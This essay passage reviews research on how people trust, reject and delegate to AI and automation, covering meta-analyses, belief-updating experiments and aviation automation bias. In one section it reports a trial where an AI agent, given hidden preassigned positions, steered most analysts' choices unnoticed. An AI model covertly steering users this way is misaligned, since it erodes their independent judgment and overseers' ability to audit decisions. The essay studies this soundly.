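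Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process*, replied that they had never meant that people always refuse medical AI. They argued that patients weigh their dislike of an automated provider against its accuracy and price. When people in one study chose among providers that were right 81%, 84% or 87% of the time, the type of provider mattered slightly more than accuracy, and price mattered much less. Accuracy could easily have mattered most if the rates had spanned more than six points. Both sides therefore agree that a large enough advantage can overcome the resistance.

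Some of the resistance may also come from a false belief that we understand how human experts decide. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge report in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* that people are reluctant to use medical AI partly because they find algorithms hard to understand and partly because they overestimate how well they understand doctors' decisions. A patient who rejects a program as a "black box" may know just as little about how the doctor reached a diagnosis.

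### What the combined studies show

Several recent meta-analyses, which pool many studies, have tried to determine whether aversion or appreciation is more common. They report effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Here a positive *d* means people favoured AI, and a negative *d* means they favoured humans.

In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) pooled 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They propose that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and see no need to tailor the decision to an individual. The effect size *d* was 0.27 when both conditions held and −0.50 when either failed. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person judging AI would give it a higher score than a random person judging a human about 58% of the time in the first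 case and 36% in the second. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people tend to favour AI for fraud detection but resist it for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis.

Results vary widely around these averages. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* divides tasks at the median rating on each condition. The average for the group most favourable to AI was 0.20, but 80% of new studies of such tasks would probably fall between −0.26 and 0.66, so some would find aversion even in this group. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the analysis cannot prove that the two conditions cause the preference.

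The supplement also describes a test in which thirteen raters judged how much logical reasoning each type of decision required. People still slightly favoured humans for decisions that required a lot of reasoning and little tailoring to the individual (*d* = −0.20). People do not seem to prefer a machine merely because a task calls for logic. They also have to think that the machine would do the task better than a person.

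Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, examined 440 effects from 76,142 people over two decades and found that consumers were mildly averse to AI on average (*d* = −0.21). Responses were more negative in areas such as transport and public safety than in business and management. They became less negative over time, especially when people judged AI's competence or performance, and the average aversion was close to zero in the most recent years. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) also found a small and shrinking reluctance across 287 effects representing over 119,000 people.

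The agreement on the trend is encouraging, although the analyses probably share many studies. It is also unclear whether people changed their minds about the same tasks or researchers began asking about different tasks and better machines. The analyses conflict on some details. Qin and colleagues found that people appreciated physical robots more than algorithms without a body, while Zehnle and colleagues found that people responded most negatively to robots.

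Institutions can also influence these preferences. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 32 experiments on ways to reduce aversion to algorithms and found an average effect of 0.23. Changes to the setting in which people encountered the algorithm had the largest effect, at 0.55. The methods they list as most promising include presenting a task as more objective and telling people how many others found the algorithm useful. Neither method requires the algorithm to be accurate, so an institution could also use them to promote a bad tool.

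### Why attitudes are a poor guide to handover

People's stated views of AI can be more or less favourable than their use of it suggests. Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation of AI in studies that measured attitudes than in studies that measured behaviour, so people may praise an AI system and still not use it. But in three experiments on hiring and assigning staff, Tatlidil (2020) found that people considered a human adviser more trustworthy than an algorithm, yet they were more likely to follow the human in only two. Skitka's students also underrated their flight aid but followed many of its wrong instructions.

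One reason for the difference is that people give up their own judgement when they choose an algorithm, but not when they only express a favourable opinion of it. In the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human forecaster tied their pay to the human, though an attitude survey would have recorded them as neutral.

People who object to AI in general may still find nothing wrong with a particular recommendation from it. Survey questions often invite people to compare humans with machines, but someone at work may see only the program's output. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025), people who evaluated answers to economic questions did not systematically favour those from humans.

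Even behaviour in these experiments falls short of delegation. A person who gives an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.45 has changed their estimate but kept control of the decision. Committing in advance to a model's next ten forecasts is closer to delegation, and experiments in which people can delegate a whole decision are closer still. Watching staff use the system on real cases, including ones it gets wrong, would be more useful for predicting what will happen in a hospital or a welfare office than asking whether they trust AI.

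People often cannot act on these preferences because someone else decides whether to use the algorithm. A hospital can adopt a program without asking its patients, and Dietvorst and colleagues note that patients often do not see the algorithms their doctors use. Patients who dislike medical AI cannot refuse a program they don't know about, and a benefits officer who would rather rely on their own judgement may have to use whatever system the office has bought.

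## Whether the belief causes the handover

People who think highly of machines may delegate more to them, but that alone would not show that the belief causes the delegation. Hospital staff might follow a program because it saves time, then come to think well of it because they use it every day. The strongest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers randomly vary one thing, such as the name attached to advice, and watch what people do.

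### A rule for delegating

Suppose all mistakes are equally bad. Someone who wants to make as many correct decisions as possible should then delegate when

believed accuracy of the machine − cost of using it > own accuracy

The burden of using a program includes fees, waiting time and the effort of checking, converted into the same units as accuracy. If a benefits officer would accept two more mistakes per hundred decisions to avoid using a program, the burden is 2 percentage points. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) describe a classic form of this idea, in which people rely on automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves.

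Suppose the officer has 1,000 decisions to make and gets 80% right alone. The officer believes the program is right 90% of the time, and using it costs nothing, so the officer expects delegating to produce 900 correct decisions instead of 800. If the program is right only 70% of the time, delegating produces 700, a loss of 100. The officer applied the rule correctly, so the loss comes entirely from overestimating the program's accuracy.

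A false belief does no harm unless it changes the choice, as these three cases show:

| Believed accuracy | True accuracy | What the officer does | Correct decisions out of 1,000 | Compared with the other choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | Delegates | 700 | 100 fewer |
| 90% | 85% | Delegates | 850 | 50 more |
| 75% | 90% | Decides alone | 800 | 100 fewer |

People can also delegate without thinking that the machine is better. If a program saves so much work that the officer would accept 15 more mistakes per hundred decisions, they will delegate to it even when they think it is right only 70% of the time, because 70 + 15 is more than 80. Fear of blame for overruling the program can have the same effect, as a later section explains.

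People may also demand more from a machine when it has more authority. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, showed 121 people advice from three chatbots on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. For new, imagined tasks, participants then chose which chatbot, if any, they would ask for advice, have write a message for them to check, or allow to act for them. They rejected all three chatbots in 12% of choices about advice and 38% of choices about acting for them. The chatbots were the same throughout, so many people who would ask a machine for advice would not let it act alone. However, the tasks were hypothetical, and people may be less cautious when a chatbot could save them real work.

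### Belief and delegation from one decision to the next

Biswas and colleagues tested the link between belief and delegation with 240 American adults, who could earn a bonus for good performance. Each person did three tasks with the same simulated AI assistant: checking grammar, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The researchers had scripted the assistant to be right 30%, 60% and 90% of the time in these tasks. Each task had ten rounds, and in each round people either answered on their own or let the assistant answer. They then saw the assistant's answer and the correct one, and estimated how likely the assistant was to be right in the next round.

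People with a higher estimate were more likely to delegate in the next round. When the researchers considered belief and self-confidence together, an estimate 10 points higher went with about 21% higher odds of delegating, and self-confidence 10 points higher went with about 14% lower odds. For someone who would otherwise delegate half the time, the first difference would raise the rate to about 55% and the second would lower it to about 46%. The two effects are opposite in direction and similar in size, as the rule implies. But people changed their behaviour much more gradually than they would have if they had followed the rule exactly, which would mean switching from never delegating to always delegating as soon as their belief in the assistant exceeded their confidence in themselves.

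People gave their estimates before making their choices, which makes it more plausible that belief influenced delegation. But the researchers measured beliefs rather than assigning them at random. Someone who likes leaving work to computers may also give generous estimates of how good computers are. In this experiment, people who generally trusted automation more started with higher estimates and delegated more. People who scored higher on AI literacy also started with higher estimates, but literacy did not reliably predict how much they delegated. Naito and Shirado's Newcomb experiments showed that people with similar opinions of a machine's accuracy can respond to it differently.

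Beliefs also carried over from one task to the next. If someone's estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their first estimate in the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since skill at one task can be some evidence of skill at another, but here it was poor evidence. The assistant was right on 90% of the picture questions and only 30% of the grammar questions, so someone who had just seen it answer the picture questions could easily expect too much from its grammar. A hospital manager who admires a chatbot's letters could make the same mistake about its diagnoses.

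### How slowly people change their minds

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for how much new evidence should change a belief. Someone might believe an assistant is right 90% of the time, as firmly as if they had seen it give nine right answers and one wrong one. Under the rule, another wrong answer should lower their estimate to nine out of eleven, or 82%. The people in the experiment changed their estimates only 0.52 times as much as the rule required, which in this example would leave the estimate at about 86%.

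The researchers worked out the length of each person's imaginary record by asking, before each task, how one right or one wrong answer would change the person's estimate. Someone who expected a large change had a short record. People revised their beliefs about half as far (0.52) as their own earlier answers implied they should. That figure comes from 3,430 revisions that passed the strictest quality checks, and looser checks gave 0.47 to 0.49.

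Slow revision leads to more mistakes when a system gets worse. Suppose the benefits officer has seen the program get 900 of 1,000 cases right, and an update then reduces its accuracy to 70%. If the officer adds each new result to the old record, the program's overall accuracy will take another 1,000 cases to fall to the officer's own 80% (1,600 out of 2,000). An officer whose belief moves half as far after each result would need about 3,000 cases to reach the same estimate. Over the extra 2,000 cases, the program would make about 200 more mistakes than the officer would have made alone.

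The long record of success makes the problem worse, because each new failure barely changes the overall success rate. Adding new results to an old record makes sense only if the program's accuracy has stayed the same. An officer who knew about the update should give the old record much less weight.

When a system gets better, slow revision leads people to reject good answers for too long. By the same arithmetic, if the program had been right in 700 of 1,000 cases and then improved to 90%, someone who follows Bayes' rule would need 1,000 further cases, and someone who moves half as far would need about 3,000. But an officer who has stopped using the program may never see its new answers, and so would not learn that it had improved. In the experiment, people saw the assistant's answer even when they had answered themselves. To give its staff the same information, an institution would have to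 keep testing a program it had rejected.

These consequences follow from the arithmetic. Biswas and colleagues did not observe them, because the assistant's accuracy stayed the same throughout each task. The section on medicine discusses physicians who kept trusting a failing AI system.

Slow revision is compatible with the finding by Dietvorst and colleagues that people abandon a statistical model after seeing it make mistakes, because a small change in belief can change the choice. Someone who thinks a program is right 81% of the time and that they are right 80% of the time will stop delegating if their estimate for the program falls by 2 points. People in the airline experiment also overestimated the model so much at first that even half of the proper revision would have been large.

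### Changing only the label

Researchers can test the effect of beliefs about machines more directly by giving everyone the same advice and changing only its stated source. In Logg and colleagues' experiment on guessing a man's weight, people moved their guesses further towards the same number when they thought it came from an algorithm. Only the description differed, so people's beliefs about the source must have caused the difference.

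An AI label can also make people less deferential. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos asked education experts to review recommended grades for student work, in a *PNAS Nexus* experiment covered by Parker's news article *Humans Monitoring AI* (2026). The recommendations were identical, but some experts read that they came from an AI algorithm and others that they came from a human grader. When a recommended grade was harsher than the expert would have given, the experts raised it more if they thought it came from AI.

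Parker reports that the gap in treatment was 22% larger under the AI label, but without the size of the gap in marks, it is hard to know how much this mattered to a student. The article suggests at one point that the AI label relaxes experts' judgement, which does not fit the result it reports.

The proposed explanation is that experts accept a colleague's harsh grade as a professional judgement but do not give a machine the same authority. If the harsh grades were mistaken, the AI label made the experts better reviewers, and students with a supposedly human grader were worse off. If the grades were fair, the experts were too quick to overrule the machine. In both cases, a student's final grade depended partly on whether the expert thought the recommended grade came from a person or an AI.

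The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the opposite results. Logg's participants were ordinary people estimating a weight, while the education experts were reviewing work in their own field, where they had good reason to trust their own judgement. Grading also leaves more room for opinion than estimating a weight, and Castelo and colleagues found that people rely less on algorithms for tasks that seem subjective.

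A label also brings several beliefs to mind at once. Someone who reads "AI" may think that the advice is accurate, that it lacks a professional's authority, or that nobody will be offended if they reject it. Label experiments therefore show that beliefs about machines can change what people do, but not that belief in machine rationality causes the change.

### Seeing the machine's reasoning

Many chatbots now display some of the reasoning that leads to their answers, which may make them look more rational. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested how this affects people who know something the AI doesn't. They had 752 people play hiring managers. Participants studied ten past hiring decisions, then judged 40 new applicants, earning a small payment for each correct decision. For each applicant, they made an initial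 decision, saw the AI's recommendation, and then made a final decision.

One group saw a message that the AI was thinking, and then only its recommendation. A second group also read a brief version of the AI's reasoning, and a third read a longer version with three lines of argument that led to the same recommendation.

For the first 20 applicants, people and the AI both had ratings of education and experience. For the other 20, people also had a rating of personality fit, which stood for what a manager might learn by meeting an applicant in person. The researchers told people that the AI lacked this rating. The formula for the correct answers gave personality fit the most weight, at 1.5, compared with 1.2 for experience and 1 for education. People therefore had good reason to overrule the AI more often in the second half.

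People were more accurate in the second half than in the first, but they improved less if they had seen the AI's reasoning. Their accuracy rose by 18.2 percentage points without the reasoning, 16.2 with the brief version and 15.0 with the long one. In the second half, their final decisions agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time without the reasoning, 81.3% with the brief version and 81.7% with the long one.

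People who read the long version still gained more than four-fifths as much accuracy as those who read nothing. Part of the difference may also arise because displaying the reasoning had already made them modestly more accurate in the first half, when people knew nothing that the AI did not, which left less room for improvement. Chen and colleagues conclude that displayed reasoning crowds out human knowledge. The agreement figures support this conclusion, but the accuracy figures may overstate the effect.

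The increased trust reported in the experiment is increased agreement with the AI, which is a measure of reliance. The experiment therefore shows that displaying reasoning makes people follow a machine more, but not whether it does so by raising their opinion of the machine. The arguments themselves may have persuaded them. The long version of the reasoning had no more effect on agreement than the brief one, which suggests that the presence of reasoning matters more than its length, though the brief version already contained one complete argument.

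The participants had also committed to an answer before they saw the AI's recommendation, so deciding first did not fully protect them. A doctor who has examined a patient is in a similar position when a program sees only the medical record. Doctors might defend their own knowledge more firmly than these participants did, or they might find reasoning in medical language more convincing.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

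In the experiments so far, people knew when they were choosing between their own answer and a machine's. That choice is less clear when someone works with an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and does the calculations while the expert makes the decisions that matter.

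To test it, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, had 50 professional analysts use Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, to evaluate an advisory service for farmers. The farming cooperative was fictional, and its board wanted to know whether to extend the service to all farms or discontinue it. The board's threshold was a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%. The analysts had to make four choices along the way, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

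| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield relative to operating costs |
| How to compare farms | Compare how much farms changed over time | Compare their levels and adjust for other differences |
| Which farms to cover | Only farms that had enrolled | All members |
| How to weight farms | Count every farm equally | Weight farms by production |

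Both options were defensible each time, but they could lead to different recommendations. Suppose nine small farms together produce half of the cooperative's crops and each gains 5% from the service, while one large farm produces the other half and gains nothing. The average gain is 4.5% if every farm counts equally and 2.5% if farms are weighted by production, and the board's threshold lies between the two.

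A coin flip decided which option an analyst's agent would favour for each choice and for the final recommendation. The researchers put this preference in hidden instructions. They also told the agent to argue honestly, not to falsify data and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. None of the analysts suspected that the agent's positions had been set in advance, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

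The analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time on the four analytical choices, where 50% would mean the agent had no influence. Even analysts who had already taken a position changed sides 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Its preference raised the chance that an analyst would recommend the same thing by 17 points, but this was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.069). Each analyst made four analytical choices but only one recommendation, so the trial had less data to detect an effect on recommendations. The agent's preferences on the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or discontinue the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. This analysis was exploratory, but it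 suggests that an agent can influence a recommendation by influencing the steps that lead to it.

The analysts' explanations gave little sign of this influence. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They were not necessarily hiding anything, since a person who finds a colleague's argument convincing may also repeat it without naming the colleague. But Turner points out that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture. An institution that audits decisions by reading the written reasons would have the same problem.

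Timing probably contributed to the agent's influence. KIberblick reports that in 77% of decisions the agent stated its position before the analyst had taken one, and that in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. The article compares this to anchoring, in which the first figure or proposal in a discussion pulls later judgements towards it. A human colleague who spoke first might have had a similar influence. The coin flips changed what the agent argued for, but the adviser was always the agent, so the trial cannot separate the effect of a machine from the effect of any confident adviser.

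Neither option was wrong, so following the agent was not over-reliance in the usual sense. The danger is that people will mistake the agent's preference for their own independent judgement. When the researchers ran the agent without assigning it preferences, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Ten teams that used it might all reach the same conclusion, and a public body might treat this as ten separate confirmations.

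### What the analysts gained, and whether trust mattered

The agent also seems to have been useful. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, says that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with it.

These gains are less certain than the coin-flip results. A second Chinese article, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), reports that the comparison group was 11 analysts who had chosen not to use AI. They may have differed from the rest in skill or working habits, and 55% of 11 is only six people. Still, the difference is large, and an agent that writes good code would plausibly prevent many coding errors. An institution that uses such a tool could then make fewer technical mistakes while also exercising less independent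 judgement.

The quality gain may depend on how much the user knows. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals with varying experience in data science used an AI agent to complete a company's hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, and they finished less as a result. The study is small, and participants chose how much to delegate, but it shows why the amount of work finished is a poor measure of whether delegation succeeded.

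The trial's results may not apply fully to ordinary work. The researchers told the agent to take a side, and they used only one task, with artificial data. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. These limitations probably don't explain an effect of 72 points, but someone with years of experience in a subject might resist the agent more.

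IT之家 reports that the analysts' trust in AI did not reliably change the agent's influence on them in the trial, and neither did their research experience, education or self-rated expertise. If they had followed the agent because they believed that machines reason better, those who trusted AI most should have followed it most.

This result is weaker evidence against the belief explanation than it may seem. With only 50 analysts, the study could have missed a moderate effect of trust. People followed the agent 86% of the time, which left little room for the most trusting to follow it more. The analysts who trusted AI least may also have been among the 11 who declined to use it. General trust in AI is also different from a belief about how well a particular agent will do a particular task, which is what predicted delegation in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues.

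Even so, the trial shows that a machine can settle many of an expert's decisions without any sign that unusual faith in machines is the cause. The delegation rule suggests why. If both options look equally defensible, the analyst has no reason to expect their own choice to be more or less accurate than the agent's. The analyst can then follow the agent to save effort, because it has already proposed an option and supplied the arguments for it. Belief in the machine may matter more earlier, when someone decides whether to use an agent at all. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning analysts to receive a favourable or unfavourable account of the agent's record, then comparing how many chose to use it and how often they followed it.

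## Automation bias in the cockpit

Airline pilots spend whole careers working with machines that rarely fail, whereas the analysts in the coin-flip trial worked with one for about an hour. Researchers developed the idea of automation bias in studies of pilots in the 1990s. Pilots of earlier airliners read the condition of their engines from rows of dials. By the 1980s, computers could fly most of a route, and the new "glass cockpits" had screens that displayed faults in words. The pilot's job became largely programming the computers and watching them work. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues noted that automated aids were also taking over "cognitive" tasks, such as navigating and diagnosing malfunctions. For example, a pilot who once compared several gauges to diagnose an engine fault could now read the answer on a screen.

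### A false fire warning

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment in which Mosier's team tested glass-cockpit pilots on simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Before the flights, the researchers reminded the pilots that an engine fire shows up on five indicators besides the computer's alert message. During the flight, the computer displayed a false fire alert, and nearly all the pilots shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

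Some of the pilots may have thought they had seen other signs that confirmed the warning. Mosier and colleagues report that pilots, when describing their decisions, were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. If an airline asked such a pilot whether they had verified the warning, the pilot might sincerely but wrongly say yes.

The pilots' own answers show that they would not endorse acting on an unconfirmed alarm as a policy, although doing so is not obviously foolish, because a real fire can destroy an aircraft. The type of equipment also seems to matter. In a separate study that Aviation Today mentions, 75% of crews with equipment that sensed the aircraft's condition shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with paper checklists.

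Mosier's team also tried to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only when they looked back through the data, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

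### The same events with and without an aid

People also miss things when no machine is involved, so an experiment needs a comparison group to show that automation causes the lapses. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published one in 1999. Its 40 students with an imperfect aid are the ones who followed most of its wrong instructions despite underrating its accuracy. Another 40 did the same simulated flight tasks using only their gauges and map. Skitka gives the average results:

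| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to 88 ordinary events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Events missed, out of 6 that the aid failed to announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while those without it missed 3% of the same events. Yet the aid improved overall performance by about five events in 100. On these scores, the aid would do net harm if errors on the 12 events it failed to announce or got wrong were more than about 1.8 times as serious as errors on ordinary events. The aid was wrong far more often than a certified cockpit system would be. If its faults had been rarer, it would have helped more, though the students might have been even less ready for the faults that remained.

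### A second person and an order to verify

Airliners carry two pilots partly so that each can catch the other's mistakes. Skitka's team tested whether a partner helps by having 48 students do the flight tasks alone and 48 pairs do them together. The "co-pilot" shared responsibility for monitoring and worked through multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The team told some participants that they could check the aid's instructions, told others that they must, and taught a third group about automation bias and how to avoid it. Half of the crews also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

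Neither a second person nor the "Verify" prompt made a significant difference to either kind of error. People who had learned about automation bias followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 for those told that they must verify and 3.84 for those told that they could. But Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that this training did not reduce omission errors. A trained person can check a wrong instruction, but has no cue to look for an event that the machine fails to announce.

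Automation bias also persisted in a companion experiment with two-pilot crews at NASA, although that study had no solo pilots for comparison. These results suggest that adding a person is an unreliable way to catch a machine's errors when both people depend on the same machine. A co-pilot can still take over from a sick colleague, share the work in an emergency and notice mistakes unrelated to automation.

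### How checking fades

In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey explained such lapses mainly as a problem of attention. In their account, a person monitors a consistently reliable machine while doing other tasks that compete for attention. Looking away from the machine helps with those tasks and usually does no harm, because the machine is usually right. The person therefore has no reason to resume checking and checks even less. Noticing a failure can break the cycle, but failures are rare and people may miss them.

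Competing tasks are essential to this account. In experiments that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published in 1993, people caught nearly all of an automated system's failures when monitoring it was their only task. They missed many more when they also had to steer and manage fuel, especially if the system's reliability had stayed constant.

People who monitor a reliable system get little practice at catching its faults. If someone reviews 20 cases a day from a system that is wrong once in 1,000 cases, they will see a fault about once every 50 working days. The chance of seeing none in 1,000 cases is 0.999^1,000, or 37%. Someone who stops checking altogether has an even chance of getting through about 690 cases, or seven working weeks, before there is a fault to miss. When they do miss one, they may never find out.

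Checking less can be reasonable. The psychologist Neville Moray objected that someone who rarely looks at a reliable display may be looking as often as they need to, so researchers should work out the best rate of checking before calling anyone complacent. If one case in 1,000 contains a fault and a check always catches it, checking every case is worthwhile only when preventing the harm from that fault justifies the effort of 1,000 checks. It easily does for an engine fire, but not for a misspelt address. The best rate is hard to judge for critical decisions because the person monitoring the system learns from experience how rare faults are, but not how much harm the next one will do.

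### Two accidents

Accident reports show why over-reliance on automation should be distinguished from confusion about what it is doing. The NASA psychologist Stephen Casner described both problems in Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014), where he spoke of mistakes by pilots who do not understand the machine and may not be paying attention. Pilots who trust a working system too much need to check it more often, while those who misunderstand it may check it and still draw the wrong conclusion.

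In July 2013 the crew of Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, was approaching San Francisco in clear weather and was too high. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2014 report, the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode that made the aircraft start to climb. He then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. He did not realise that, in that mode, this stopped the automatic throttle from controlling speed. The aircraft slowed to about 103 knots, when its target was 137, and struck a seawall short of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died.

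The pilot's misunderstanding explains why he expected the throttle to maintain speed, but the airspeed was displayed in front of the crew throughout. The board attributed their poor monitoring of it to expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. It also criticised the complexity of the system, Boeing's documentation and the airline's training. Milder confusion of this kind occurs in everyday flying. An AeroSafety World (2010) article on a survey of US airline pilots gives the example of pilots who reprogram the flight computer after a late runway change and do not notice that the descent mode has changed.

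Air France flight 447 is a poorer example of automation bias, although writers often cite it. The Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic in June 2009 when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The French investigation bureau, the BEA, explains in its 2012 final report that the autopilot disconnected because the speed readings disagreed. One of the co-pilots then pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, which is called a stall. The crew never recognised the stall, although a warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

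The automation returned control to the crew, who then failed to act on a correct stall warning. This is closer to under-reliance, since they had not accepted a wrong answer from the automation. There may also have been some over-reliance, because the BEA considered that a display showing pilots where to point the nose may have encouraged the co-pilot to keep it up. The stall warning was also confusing, because it stopped when the measured speed became very low and came back when the nose dropped, so lowering the nose, which was the right action, seemed to set it off. Surprise, this design flaw and a lack of practice at flying by hand at high altitude explain more of the accident than too much trust in the automation.

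### Safeguards that most AI systems lack

Aviation has unusually strong defences against these problems. Regulators certify an aircraft's systems before it carries passengers. Pilots can report mistakes confidentially to schemes such as the one NASA has run since 1976, so that other airlines can learn of a confusing mode before it causes a crash. Flight recorders let investigators reconstruct what the machine and the crew each did. Airline pilots return regularly to simulators, where an instructor can make the automation fail several times in an afternoon, giving them experience of faults they might not meet in years of ordinary flying. European regulators are revising the rules for simulators, and Halldale's *EASA Announces 'The Most Significant Evolution of Flight Simulation Qualification in Europe'* describes standards based on what a simulator can do and on matching each training task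 to a suitable device.

A welfare office that buys a risk program usually has no equivalent of these defences. Its staff may never practise on cases that the program gets wrong, and a supplier can change the program without anyone outside testing it again. Even in aviation the defences are incomplete, since the automatic throttle on Asiana 214 was certified and working as designed. Regulators are still deciding what to require of AI. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) was moving towards separate requirements for different uses of AI.

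### Flying with fewer pilots

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed a larger handover, in which one pilot would fly the cruise alone on long flights while the other slept. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) assessed this idea for EASA in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*. European rules require two pilots on commercial aircraft that have jet engines or more than nine passenger seats. A pilot may already take a "controlled rest" of up to 45 minutes in the cockpit. Under the proposal, one pilot would be alone for 120 to 150 minutes.

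In one of the project's simulator experiments, crews who had to cut the solo period short found it hard to work as a team again, partly because the resting pilot had just woken and had not followed events. Grogginess did not measurably affect the crews' performance, but earlier research suggests it can last up to 35 minutes. The researchers gave the crews no procedure for briefing a pilot who had just woken, and a good one might reduce the problem. Something similar happened on Air France 447. The captain was resting when the autopilot disconnected, and when he returned to the cockpit, neither co-pilot could explain what was wrong.

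EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that cruising with one pilot at work was as safe as cruising with two. Its concerns were undetected incapacitation, fatigue, grogginess after sleep, physiological needs such as toilet breaks, and the loss of cross-checks between pilots. Its conclusion does not establish that solo cruising is dangerous. Rutten and colleagues could not judge some of the proposed safeguards because the manufacturers had not supplied the details.

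EASA has therefore turned to "smart cockpits", which would monitor pilots' alertness and reduce their workload, and wants them shown to work with two pilots first. *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reports that the agency had planned to decide on smaller crews in 2027. The pilots' union ALPA, which is protecting jobs as well as safety, warns in *RCO Update The Fight to Keep Two Pilots on the Flight Deck* (2025) that the pressure for smaller crews continues. As of 2026, European airliners must still have two pilots. In the United States, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (Godlewski, 2026) reports that the Federal Aviation Administration withdrew permission to fly certain Cessna Citations, which are much smaller jets, with one pilot, citing safety concerns and widespread failure to follow the earlier rules.

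### Rational or merely reliable

Pilots might defer to automation because they think it reasons better than they do, or because it has nearly always been right. Skitka suggested to Aviation Today that people may treat computers as authorities that are smarter than their users. She also suggested causes that don't depend on this belief, such as people taking mental shortcuts and making less effort when they share a task, even with a machine.

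Later experiments by Skitka's team favour an explanation based on reliability. The researchers asked 70 students to imagine an airliner with smoke in the cabin, where the computer indicated a fault in one engine and the gauges indicated a fault in the other. In 18 versions of the problem, the students read how often each source was right and chose which engine to shut down. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01. Most students followed whichever source was more reliable, and a similar story about a car also produced no preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people who follow a machine's wrong instruction have probably failed to check the other evidence, rather than checked it and dismissed it because it contradicted the machine.

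These students had the reliability figures in front of them and no aircraft to fly, so the result cannot show what busy pilots think. The earlier flight experiment gives some evidence that beliefs also matter. Students who thought the aid made them more accurate tended to follow more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of .59), as did those who felt it relieved them of responsibility (.66). But they answered these questions after the flights, so they may have been making sense of what they had already done. People can also believe that an aid improves accuracy without believing that it reasons, just as they can trust a smoke alarm.

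Pilots seem to defer to automation mostly because it has a good record and they are busy. Teaching them that computers do not really think would probably change little, since few pilots shut down an engine because they believe the warning system is intelligent. Showing students how the system fails has at least reduced their commission errors. A newly installed AI system has no comparable record, so people who defer to it from the first day must have some other reason, such as its apparent intelligence, its maker's reputation or an employer's instructions.

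## Deference and its opposite in medicine

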